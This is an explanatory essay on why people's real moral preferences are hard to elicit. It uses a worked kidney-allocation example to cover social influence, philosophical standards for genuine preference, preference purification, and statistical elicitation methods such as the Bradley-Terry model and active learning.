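# Social influence on moral preferences, and why a person's real moral preferences are hard to elicit

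## Moral preferences, judgments and the ways of asking about them

A moral preference is a person's ranking of one option above another on moral grounds, such as the view that one patient rather than another should receive a scarce kidney. Psychologists, economists and philosophers study these preferences, as do, more recently, researchers who want software to help with such decisions. They elicit preferences by asking questions, offering choices or watching what people do. This is difficult because people's moral preferences shift as they talk to others and learn what others think, and because the answer a researcher records may not match any preference the person holds.

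Both difficulties turn up in a small case. Ana must say which of two patients should get the only kidney. One would gain more years of life from it; the other has dependent children. On Monday Ana chooses the patient with more years to gain. On Tuesday she hears her colleagues discuss the case, and most of them favour the parent. On Wednesday she answers the same question again and chooses the parent. At least five things could have happened:

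- Ana slipped. Her ranking was the same on both days, and one answer came out wrong because she was tired or misread the form.
- She had no ranking to report and put one together while answering, from whatever came to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. On Monday she happened to think about years, on Wednesday about children.
- She hid her view. Her private ranking never moved, and on one of the two days she said what she thought others wanted to hear (preference falsification).
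- She conformed. The parent rose to the top of her ranking because her colleagues had put the parent there.
- She revised her view for reasons. Somebody on Tuesday raised a consideration that bears on the question, such as what the loss of a parent does to a child, and Ana would have followed it just as readily if it had pointed the other way.

Ana's two answers are consistent with all five explanations. Even if we knew that she hid her view, we wouldn't know in which answer. She may have hidden it on Wednesday to please her colleagues, or on Monday because she thought a responsible person ought to count years. The explanations can also combine. If she made up her answer on Monday, her colleagues could easily have swayed her on Tuesday.

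A third answer would help a little. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) describes a study in which people judged the same sacrificial dilemmas (cases where killing one person would save several) three times. Changes between the first two rounds tended not to last into the third, and three measures of reflective or open-minded thinking did not predict who changed. This is evidence against reasoned revision as the usual cause, at least for those dilemmas, because someone persuaded by an argument would normally stay persuaded. But if Ana went back to her first choice on Friday, a slip, a constructed preference or a hidden view could still explain why she had changed it.

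### The preference relation

Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, write A ≻ B when someone strictly prefers A to B, and A ∼ B when she is indifferent between them. Weak preference, A ≽ B, means that she either strictly prefers A to B or is indifferent. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry both treat a few rules as part of what these terms mean. One is asymmetry, which says that if Ana strictly prefers A to B, she does not also strictly prefer B to A. The rule applies only to preferences held at the same time, so Ana can rank the patients one way on Monday and the other way on Wednesday without contradicting herself. Her switch alone is not evidence that she is irrational.

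Philosophers argue more about transitivity, the requirement that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that, under this requirement, a single preference often cannot change alone. Call the patient with more years to gain L and the parent P, and add a third patient, W, who has waited longest. Suppose that Ana's ranking on Monday was L ≻ W ≻ P, and on Wednesday she puts P above L. If nothing else changes, her preferences form a circle, P ≻ L ≻ W ≻ P. To restore transitivity, she must also either move W above L or move W below P. An investigator could therefore ask her about W to see whether those preferences have changed too, as they should if she has really changed her ranking and not just slipped on one question. The result would be only weak evidence, because people's actual preferences are not always transitive.

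A person's ranking is complete if, for any two options, they either prefer one or are indifferent. It seems unlikely that anyone has a complete moral ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of gap. Some can close in only one way, because the person has a settled ranking that they would reach by thinking harder or learning more. Others could close in several ways, and nothing determines in advance which. A few may never close, because the person cannot put the competing considerations on one scale, as when comparing the death of two acquaintances with the death of one friend. If further thought could have led Ana to only one answer on Monday, she had a settled ranking for her answer to reflect. If it could have led her to either patient, she formed her preference when she was asked, so her answer could not have misreported an earlier one.

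Gaps are also easy to confuse with indifference, because Ana shrugs in both cases. The standard way to separate them is to improve one option slightly and ask again. If Ana was indifferent, learning that L would live one month longer than the doctors first thought should tip her toward L. If she still can't say which patient she prefers, the two were incomparable for her. Critics object to the test partly because it assumes that Ana values the extra month.

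A person's ranking can change without any change in what she fundamentally cares about. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences, which rest on other preferences together with beliefs, from fundamental preferences, which do not. Someone who learns which of two lottery tickets has won will prefer that ticket, though she wanted the winning one all along. The same can happen when someone chooses which patient gets a kidney. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana cares only about expected years of life, meaning the years a transplant would add multiplied by its chance of success. On Monday she believes that a transplant has a 90 per cent chance of success in either patient and would add 20 years for L and 12 for P. The expected gain is 0.9 × 20 = 18 years for L and 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 for P, so she picks L. On Tuesday a colleague tells her that L's chance is only 50 per cent. L's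 expected gain falls to 10 years, below P's 10.8, so she switches to P, the parent. P's children played no part in the switch, and her fundamental preference for more years over fewer has not changed.

Decision theory handles that kind of revision easily. It has more difficulty when Ana learns no new fact about either patient but starts giving children a weight she never gave them before. Strohmaier and Messerli hold that fundamental preferences sometimes change like this, while an older view holds that only beliefs change and fundamental preferences only seem to.

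### Judgments, values and attitudes

A preference always compares two options, which a judgment about a case need not do. Ana may judge that giving the kidney to either patient would be acceptable, or that either choice would wrong somebody, and still prefer one choice to the other.

A general value, such as the value of a longer life, concerns a property that many cases can share. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the distinction with paint colours. Wanting this living room to be pink rather than grey is a preference about one state of affairs, whereas preferring pink to grey is a preference about a property. Ana could care about years of life and about children all week, with no change in either value, and still switch patients, because the two values together don't determine how much each should count here. An attitude is looser still, since it is only a favourable or unfavourable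 leaning toward something, such as organ donation, and doesn't imply any ranking of L and P.

An investigator who confuses these can get the wrong answer, and even two ways of asking for the same comparison can produce different answers. *Moral preference reversals* reports studies that put the same moral comparison to people through different tasks. In a choice task the participant picks an option, in a rating task she scores each one, and in a matching task she supplies the number that would make the two equally good. In Ana's case, she would say how many years L would have to gain for L's claim to equal the parent's. One comparison was between directly killing one person to save many and indirectly killing one person to save a few. Participants favoured the direct killing more often under matching than under choice or rating, and the pattern held when the same people did more than one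 task. So Ana might have reversed her judgment even with no colleagues involved, merely because she was asked to choose on Monday and to give a number on Wednesday. The studies support the view that people sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot, but they don't establish how often.

### Mental states or summaries of choice

In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) set out two views of what makes it true that Ana prefers L. Behaviourists hold that talk of preferences only redescribes what people do. In the usual version, revealed preference theory, strictly preferring L to P means never choosing P when L is available. Mentalists hold that a preference is a real state of mind that helps cause the choice and so can explain it.

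Ana's case is a problem for the behavioural reading. Her choices show no strict preference between the patients if we look at the whole week, or opposite preferences on Monday and Wednesday if we look at each day separately. Either way, the reading leaves nothing more to ask about those two choices. It also rules out saying that she hid her view on Wednesday, because it treats her choice that day as her preference.

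Manners alone can make a person's choices a poor guide to their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the basket when the alternative is nothing, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices break a standard consistency rule for choice, although there is no reason to think the orange makes her like apples more.

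Dietrich and List think behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. In the same way, a choice can be evidence of a preference without being the preference, and there is no good reason to exclude other evidence, such as what people tell an interviewer. One reply, *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, argues that the two camps are not sharply divided. If a preference is defined by its role in producing behaviour, then claims about preferences become claims about how a person would respond to various situations. "Ana privately prefers L" would mean something like "Ana would pick L in a secret ballot". That seems a fair point, and in practice both camps could recommend the same secret ballot. But anyone who accepts it has gone beyond Ana's two actual choices to ask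 about choices she never made.

Mentalists disagree about what kind of state a preference is. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, takes preferences to be total subjective comparative evaluations, or judgments that one thing is better than another with everything counted. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), objected that economists neither use nor need an explicit definition of that kind, and Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defended it against him and other critics. The dispute matters here because a total evaluation would include Ana's wish to stay on good terms with her colleagues, so she may have acted on her total preference when she chose the parent on Wednesday. Her moral preference is the ranking she would give on moral grounds alone, which may differ from her total preference.

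### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is what a person reports when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices, usually choices with something at stake. Moral preferences are hard to infer from choices because few people ever face the relevant ones, such as deciding who gets a kidney. Social influence can also affect choices as well as answers, since people act in front of others too.

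An answer to a question can be treated as a piece of behaviour or as a report. If it is behaviour, the speaker may be using it for other ends, such as privacy or status, so a false answer is no surprise. An answer has more authority as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, but then false answers are hard to explain. Ana's case calls for some of both views, because she probably knows things about her own ranking that nobody else can see, and she also has a reason to be careful about what she says on the ward.

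### Kinds of influence and depths of change

The colleagues could have influenced Ana in two ways. Under normative influence, a person moves toward others' views to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. Under informational influence, she does so because she takes their views as evidence of what is right. The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard introduced these terms in their 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* and wrote that the two usually occur together.

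Their experiment shows how one might separate them. Students matched the lengths of lines after learning of unanimous wrong answers from three others. On average, they made about 7 errors in the direction of those answers when face to face with the others, and about 6 when they sat behind partitions and answered by button. Much of the influence therefore remained without a visible audience, which suggests that the students were treating the others' answers as information. But many of the students behind partitions had not realised that their answers were anonymous, so some of those 6 errors may still reflect a wish to fit in. When the experimenters told students behind partitions that they belonged to a group competing for theatre tickets, the figure doubled to about 12, so membership of even a trivial group increased the influence. The students were judging lengths, which can be measured,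 whereas Ana is making a moral judgment. Her colleagues' views can be evidence for her only if they know something about the patients that she doesn't, or are better than she is at weighing such claims.

Compliance changes only what a person says in front of others, while acceptance also changes what she thinks in private. If Ana complied on Wednesday, she was hiding her view. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) describes an early experiment of his in which schoolchildren heard a message about comic books that went against their own opinions and then wrote essays. Those who were strongly encouraged to agree, and were sure of a reward for it, agreed most in their essays. But those with more freedom changed their minds most, according to questionnaires before and after.

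Textbooks tend to pair the terms off. *Influencing and Conforming*, for example, treats private acceptance as the normal result of informational influence. But the pairing doesn't always hold. Kelman found a simple split between public conformity and private acceptance too crude, and added a process he called identification, in which a person adopts a view as part of a relationship that matters to how she sees herself. (He also used "compliance" more narrowly, for going along to win a reward or approval.) Someone who adopts a view through identification really believes it, but the belief depends on social support, and she tends to express it when the relationship is on her mind. Ana might sincerely rank the parent first while at work with her colleagues, and find a month after changing jobs that she no longer does.

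## What would make a preference a person's real one

If Ana ranks the parent first while she works with these colleagues and stops after she leaves, she may have been sincere both times. To say that only one of the rankings was really hers, we need a standard for choosing between them. The main candidates for her real preference are the one she holds stably, the one she would hold if she were informed and made no errors, the one she endorses on reflection, and the one that remains after she adjusts her principles and her judgments about cases to fit each other.

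### Four standards

On the stable standard, Ana's real preference is the one she keeps returning to. An investigator asks her about the patients many times, on good days and bad, and takes the answer she gives most often, so one misread form among twenty doesn't change the result. But a ranking can be stable because it rests on a false belief that nobody has corrected. Some preferences also change with the choice they are supposed to guide. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she stays single. Ana could likewise come to prefer the option she rejected. If she gives L the kidney, she may regret what it meant for the parent's children, and if she gives it to the parent, she may regret the years of life L lost.

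Under the informed standard, Ana's real preference is the one she would have if she knew the facts and reasoned without mistakes. The economist John Harsanyi appealed to the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice, and the philosopher Richard Brandt defended a similar view. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes this demanding version from a modest one that requires only accurate information and considered judgment. If Ana cares only about expected years and her colleague was right about L's lower chance of success, then by the informed standard her real preference on Monday was for the parent, even though she chose L.

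That result is plausible, and it helps explain why people like the standard. Loeb (1995) rejects such theories but thinks they have lasted because they fit two strong intuitions about value, one about motivation and the other about knowledge. For Ana, this means roughly that her real preference must be able to motivate her, and that it must be possible for her to be wrong about it.

The endorsed standard draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want the craving not to move him. Ana may notice that she leans toward parents because she has small children herself, and wish that she didn't. Under the endorsed standard, the leaning is then not her real preference, however steady and well informed it is. The standard can't classify the leaning if she has never asked herself whether she approves of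 it, which is probably common.

The political philosopher John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium. A person sets her general principles beside her judgments about particular cases, and where they clash she gives up whichever she is less sure of, until everything fits. On the equilibrium standard, her real preference is the one she has at the end. Leonard Savage, a statistician, recorded himself doing something close to this with gambles, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, retell the episode. Savage pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

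| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

He had first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Those choices conflict with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility *u* of each prize by its probability and adding the results. If *u*(nothing) is 0, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that *u*(500,000) > 0.10 × *u*(2,500,000) + 0.89 × *u*(500,000). Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves 0.11 × *u*(500,000) > 0.10 × *u*(2,500,000). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means the reverse.

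Savage accepted the theory, so he looked for a preference to give up. In each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so he ignored them. That left a choice between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the sure sum, switched to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they doubt that it led to the one correct answer. Savage introduced a third choice and let it settle the other two because he felt surer about it. Someone who started from a different choice might have ended with a different set of consistent preferences. Ana's equilibrium could likewise depend on which case she happened to think of first.

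### A case where the standards disagree

If we add a few invented details to Ana's case, each of the four standards gives a different answer. Suppose she still expects L to gain 18 years and the parent 10.8, but L's true figure is 10. The example also includes W again, the patient who has waited longest, whose expected gain is 9 years.

- An investigator asks Ana the question twenty times over six months. She usually goes by expected years and picks L sixteen times, so her stable preference is for L.
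- If she knew L's true chance, she would pick the parent, whose 10.8 years would then be the largest gain.
- Ana dislikes how readily she counts years. She wishes that waiting time moved her more, so the preference she endorses is for W.
- Still mistaken about L's chance, she tests her principle that more years are better against other cases. She finds that she can't accept passing someone over for a modest gain, and amends the principle so that differences under ten years don't count. The largest difference here is nine, so she would draw lots.

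Someone could merge the standards, say by correcting Ana's beliefs before she adjusts her principles. She would still draw lots and still wish she cared more about waiting. The investigator therefore has to choose a standard before looking for the answer, and can't tell from Ana's twenty replies which one to choose.

### Purification and the inner rational agent

Behavioural economists have worked mostly with the informed standard, because they kept finding preferences in their experiments that seemed to need correcting. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students received the mug first and could sell it back, and their median valuation was $7.12. The difference looks irrational because both groups faced the same possible outcomes, but it doesn't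 show that either valuation is the mistaken one.

Preference purification is an attempt to get past such effects. The economist treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to work out the person's purified preference, the one they would supposedly have without errors of information, attention or reasoning. In a medical version by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave conflicting answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits a model that allows for distorted probabilities and an extra dislike of losses, removes both distortions, and chooses according to the preferences that remain.

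Hausman also favours purification, and the list of distortions that Infante and colleagues quote from him includes conformity as well as inattention and addiction. Someone using that list to purify Ana's preferences would discard her switch to the parent if she had conformed and keep it if a colleague had given her a good reason, so they would first need to know which had happened.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

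1. People's choices vary with features of the situation that have little to do with their interests, such as which dish stands at the front of a cafeteria counter.
2. Purifiers take as their standard what the person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
3. The standard is useful only if that choice stays the same across situations. Otherwise the purifier is back where she started.
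4. Purifiers want the purified preference to express the person's own judgment. It doesn't simply track an outside quantity, such as her income or her health, so it can't get its consistency from one.
5. Its consistency must therefore come from her own reasoning. She must have a capacity which, if nothing disturbed it, would rank the options in the same way in every situation.
6. That capacity is the inner rational agent, and her ordinary psychology is the shell that gets in its way.
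7. No psychological theory gives grounds for believing in such a capacity, and sound reasoning may leave some options unranked.

They conclude that a choice can change with the situation without being a mistake, and that there may be no error-free preference behind it.

To support the last premise, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but otherwise has the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe. Joe chooses cake or fruit according to which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly what each would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't determine how much health should count against enjoyment, he has no ranking to act on, and he can follow the same inclination as Joe without making an error in reasoning. An equally gifted Ana might know everything about both patients and still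 be unable to work out from the facts how many years of life a child's loss of a parent is worth.

The argument is compatible with people making plain errors. A household makes one when confusing tariffs lead it to pay more than it needs to for the same energy. Ana's false belief about L's chances is the same sort of error. It is much harder to say that she is wrong to give children the weight she does.

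Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replied that purification does not require an inner agent. ("Econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economic theory.) Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes these ordinary facts about Joe as evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, so his purified preference is for fruit.

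In their reply to Hausman, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) add detail to the example. Their Joe cares about both health and small pleasures, and he values spontaneity as well as keeping resolutions. In the cafeteria, with the cake in front of him, he weighs these in favour of cake. At the mirror he weighs them differently and regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money and had to settle for the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that in the cafeteria. To treat Joe's judgment at the mirror as authoritative, Hausman must suppose that Joe has a capacity to weigh these things correctly and that it failed him at the counter. This capacity is all that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden mean by an inner rational agent.

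Asking Joe which setting shows his true self wouldn't help, they add, because his answer may also depend on the setting. The endorsed standard has the same problem, since Ana might disown her leaning toward parents when she is at work and embrace it when she is at home with her children.

The rejoinder weakens Hausman's example, but it also makes the original charge more modest. It treats the inner agent as only an assumed capacity for consistent judgment, so it no longer accuses purifiers of believing in a hidden person. It objects instead that they have no general reason to expect consistent judgments, which is harder to answer.

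### Coherence instead of correct reasoning

Defenders of preference purification can also drop the appeal to correct reasoning and require only coherence. Fumagalli does this, arguing that the standard concerns how informed and consistent a preference is, whatever psychological process produced it. In a more exact version, a person's purified preferences are those of an imaginary counterpart who has coherent beliefs, intentions and preferences but is otherwise as much like her as possible. The counterpart need not exist inside her, since she could become coherent by luck or because a friend pointed out an inconsistency.

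This avoids the inner agent, but several coherent counterparts may be equally close to the actual person. Take Ana's circle of preferences from before, P ≻ L ≻ W ≻ P. Reversing any one comparison repairs it:

- Reversing P ≻ L gives L ≻ W ≻ P.
- Reversing L ≻ W gives W ≻ P ≻ L.
- Reversing W ≻ P gives P ≻ L ≻ W.

Each repair requires a single change and puts a different patient first. Fumagalli points to experiments in which people were willing to revise intransitive choices once they noticed the problem. That is evidence that people accept consistency as a standard, but not evidence for one repair over another.

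Some defenders answer that other evidence can break the tie. If someone's intention to stay healthy clashes with her intention to eat cake, the common view that health is good for people is a reason to keep the first. They can say this because they treat preferences as one kind of evidence about what is good for a person. In Ana's case, the tie-breaker would have to be a moral view, perhaps that parents come first. If the investigator supplies that view, the result is no longer just Ana's preference. If Ana supplies it, the investigator must ask whether it is really hers, which again requires choosing a standard.

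### Rosati's objection

Connie Rosati's objection to the informed standard is about what a person could know all at once. Her paper *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) discusses theories on which something is good for a person if a fully informed version of her would want it for her. Rosati describes the ideal behind these theories as a "birds-eye point of view" that takes in all of someone's possible lives, including how each would seem to her while living it.

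In a review of the paper, Norlin (1995) explains the difficulty by comparing the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream flavor. Someone who eats licorice ice cream ends up with the same tastes as if she had chosen peach. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity means choosing which sensibilities to keep, and appreciating either life fully takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

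Ana's problem may be worse, because the lives are other people's. To be fully informed in this sense, she would have to know what it is like to lose a parent at six, to wait years for a kidney, and to gain twenty years at L's age. She would probably weigh the case differently just after living through the child's grief than just after living through L's relief. It isn't clear what further experience could help her decide which reaction to trust.

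Rosati also doubts that the adviser would have any authority. A person who lacks empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want for her. Murphy (1999) reports a related objection from David Sobel, who argued that people can value things as they do partly because of the limitations that full information would remove.

Norlin thinks Rosati doesn't prove that such an adviser is impossible, and that her arguments work only against a standard that requires *full* information. Rosati might accept a standard that asked only for what the person is capable of knowing. So her arguments probably don't defeat Fumagalli's modest version, but he still has to say how much information is enough, which he allows may vary with the person and the choice.

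### If there is no preference to find

Sceptics think people often have no prior preference on unfamiliar questions, so Ana probably constructed hers when she was asked on Monday. Experiments on constructed preferences lend this view some support. She could still have other moral preferences, and may have been sure for years that kidneys should not go to the highest bidder.

Even if the sceptics are right, an investigator could look for comparisons that hold in every setting. Fumagalli describes an approach by the economists Bernheim and Rangel that counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If her choices vary, the comparison is indeterminate, unless some of them rested on a demonstrable misunderstanding of the options. Ana's two answers make the comparison between L and P indeterminate. But she might always pick L when L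 would gain thirty years more than the parent, and never when L would gain only one year more. The investigator could then report a range for how many years she thinks parenthood is worth, rather than a single figure.

The investigator could also build a consistent summary of Ana's answers without claiming to have found it in her mind. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation. An economist who models where unemployed people live may have to assign each of them one home, though some have two addresses and others have none, but doesn't claim to have found out where they truly live. A hospital could likewise fit a rule to Ana's answers, as long as nobody presented the rule as what she had thought all along.

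A more ambitious aim would be to help Ana form a preference by giving her accurate facts, enough time and a good range of cases. The informed and equilibrium standards would then serve as advice on how to make up one's mind, which may be their best use. The resulting preference would be hers, but the procedure would have partly produced it.

### Moral preferences and tastes

Most of this dispute is about mugs, cakes and gambles, but a moral preference differs from preferences of that kind because the person who holds it can worry that it is mistaken. Savage could settle his preference by consulting what he called his "purely personal taste". It would be odd for someone who prefers peach ice cream to licorice to worry that she ought to prefer licorice. But Ana's moral ranking may be sincere, stable and free of factual error, and she may still suspect that she ought to rank things differently.

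Philosophers disagree about what such a mistake would be. *On the limits of idealized values* contrasts two views of how a thing's value relates to the attitudes of an idealised version of a person. On the first view, the idealised person recognises a value that already exists, so Ana is mistaken when she fails to recognise a moral value. On the second, the idealised person's attitude makes the thing valuable for the actual person, so Ana is mistaken when her ranking differs from the one her idealised attitudes would support. On either view, she has a reason not to treat her present preference as final, which people seldom have when a preference is a matter of taste.

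If Ana hears that most people order peach, she has little reason to start preferring it, but if she hears that most of her colleagues would choose the parent, she may reasonably wonder whether they noticed something she missed. An investigator who tried to find her real preference by removing all of her colleagues' influence might therefore also remove something she learned from them.

Arbitrary influences are also more serious in moral choices. SuperReasoner wrongs nobody by choosing between cake and fruit based on how they are displayed. But if Ana found that nothing settled the choice between patients L and P, and picked the name at the top of the form, she could give the other patient no reason for who got the kidney. She might well prefer to draw lots.

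Because people can be wrong about morality, an investigator may also be tempted to correct their preferences too much. If an investigator keeps revising Ana's ranking until it seems right, the result describes what the investigator thinks she ought to prefer rather than what she does prefer on moral grounds. Suppose someone believes that rich patients deserve kidneys more than poor ones, knows all the relevant facts, endorses the belief on reflection and holds it for life. By the stable, informed and endorsed standards, this is that person's real moral preference, however wrong it is.

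## Learning a person's moral preferences from their choices

After settling on a standard, an investigator still has to infer Ana's preference from her answers. Computer scientists have tried to automate this step because they want software that can predict what a person would say about cases she has never seen. Their usual method treats what a person tends to choose as her preference and departures from that pattern as noise, so it comes closest to the stable standard.

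Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, describe the method in general form. For kidneys it goes like this:

1. Describe each patient by a few features, such as years of life gained, number of dependants and years on the waiting list.
2. Show Ana two patients at a time and record which one she would give the kidney.
3. Assume that her preferences take a certain form, usually a weighted sum of the features, and search for the weights that best fit her choices.
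4. Use those weights to predict her choices between new pairs of patients, and count how often the predictions are right.

Researchers call the weighted sum a utility function, but Ana doesn't have to be a utilitarian to have one. For example, she could put weight on a patient's past crimes.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from weights to predictions, researchers often use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Each patient has a positive score *p*, and the probability that Ana picks L over the parent P is

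P(L over P) = *p*(L) / (*p*(L) + *p*(P)).

To connect the scores with the features, let *u* be a patient's weighted sum and set *p* = e^*u*. The formula then becomes

P(L over P) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(L) − *u*(P))).

The difference *u*(L) − *u*(P) is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that Ana picks L.

Suppose the fit gives Ana a weight of 0.08 per year of life and 0.4 per dependant. L would gain 15 more years than the parent, and the parent has 2 more dependants. The years contribute 15 × 0.08 = 1.2 in L's favour, and the dependants contribute 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 in the parent's. The log-odds of Ana choosing L are therefore 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which gives odds of e^0.4, or about 1.5 to 1, and a probability of about 60 per cent.

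The ratio of the two weights is an exchange rate, so here one dependant counts for as much as 0.4 / 0.08 = 5 years. If both weights were twice as large, the exchange rate would be the same, but the log-odds would be 0.8 and the probability about 69 per cent. The size of the weights therefore depends on how consistently Ana answers, and someone who cares deeply about both features but is often distracted will get small weights.

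To fit the model, a computer tries many possible weights and keeps those that make the recorded answers most probable. The fit is usually a compromise. In an illustration from *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), by Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 100 people choose between each pair of three patients, *a*, *b* and *c*. They pick *a* over *b* 63 times, *b* over *c* 58 times and *a* over *c* 72 times. Under the model, the odds of *a* over *c* equal the odds of *a* over *b* multiplied by the odds of *b* over *c*. Those are 63/37, or about 1.70, and 58/42, or about 1.38, so the odds of *a* over *c* should be about 2.35, which is 70 per cent rather than 72. The best-fitting scores for the three patients are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, and each percentage they predict is off by about a point.

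### Strict rules and thresholds

The model describes Ana well only if she really does trade years against dependants. Suppose instead that she follows a strict rule, "dependants first". The patient with more dependants gets the kidney, and she looks at years only if the numbers are equal. No number of years would then make up for a dependant, but the model has to find one anyway. Say that the survey never offered a difference of more than 25 years, and that the fit came out at 0.1 per year and 3 per dependant. (These weights are invented too.)

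| Pair | What Ana does | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One more dependant against 25 more years | Always picks the dependant | 62% for the dependant |
| One more dependant against 40 more years | Always picks the dependant | 27% for the dependant |
| Equal dependants, one more year | Always picks the longer life | 52% for the longer life |

Larger weights would make the model's predictions more certain for pairs like those in the survey. But if the ratio of the weights stayed the same, the model would still predict that Ana switches once the difference passes 30 years, and she would never switch.

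Thresholds cause errors even inside the range of the survey. Suppose Ana cares only whether a patient has any dependants at all, and goes by years when both patients do or neither does. She sees two pairs:

- One patient has one dependant. The other has none and would gain ten more years. Ana picks the patient with the dependant.
- One patient has two dependants. The other has one and would gain ten more years. Both have dependants, so Ana picks the longer life.

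In both pairs, one patient is ahead by one dependant and the other by ten years. A weighted sum depends only on those differences, so it must give the same prediction for both pairs. If the pairs come up equally often, its best prediction is a 50 per cent chance of Ana choosing each patient. She will look as if she values one dependant the same as ten years and can't decide between them, although she never hesitated.

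### Weights in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues put elicited weights into a working algorithm for kidney exchange, in which patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with one another. A computer searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie. Suppose two patients each have blood type B and a donor of type A, and a third has type A and a donor of type B. The third can swap with either of the others but not both. A standard algorithm may pick either one, depending on details of the software.

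The researchers wanted to use people's moral views to break such ties. In surveys run in 2016 and 2017, they first asked 100 people to name attributes that a kidney policy morally ought or ought not to consider. Age came first, with 80 people saying it ought to be considered and 10 saying it ought not, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Dependants came fourth, with 18 people for and 5 against, and the researchers left them out of the next stage.

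Freedman and colleagues then invented eight patients by combining two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (skin cancer in remission or no other major problem). Another 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 pairs. The young, healthy, light drinker was chosen in 94.0 per cent of comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in remission in 6.4 per cent. With only eight profiles, they could give each its own Bradley-Terry score without assuming that the effects of the attributes add up, so they avoided the trouble with thresholds. Scoring each profile separately wouldn't be practical with many features that can each take many values.

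The top profile scored 1 and the runner-up, the same patient with skin cancer in remission, scored 0.236. The scores measure how predictably one profile beats another, and people can agree almost unanimously about a small difference, so the scores don't show that saving the first patient is four times as important. The survey also never asked anyone to choose between different numbers of patients, such as two with one profile or three with another, so the researchers didn't let the weights reduce the number of transplants. The algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the weights to choose among the solutions that reached it.

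In simulations of five years of matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the weights. But with the weights, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Most of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those where the patient has blood type O. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, the results hardly changed, so the order of the profiles mattered much more than the exact weights. They presented this as a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange, partly because the people surveyed might not be representative and had no expert advice on matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer.

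Another problem for an investigator interested in Ana is that the weights describe a group. If 60 per cent of answers favour one profile, everybody may waver, or 60 per cent of people may always choose it and the rest never do. Sheraz, Kremer and colleagues, in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, fit separate models to individuals and to the group. Finding Ana's own weights requires asking her many questions.

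### Choosing the next question

Active learning reduces the number of questions a person has to answer. The software uses the answers so far to choose the next pair likely to be most informative. Suppose Ana's earlier answers suggest that she counts a dependant as worth between 2 and 12 years. Asking her to weigh one dependant against 20 years would reveal almost nothing, because her answer is predictable. Asking about 7 years would cut the range in half. If she picks the dependant, the range becomes 7 to 12, and the next question can be about 9 or 10 years. Five such questions would narrow the range from ten years to about four months.

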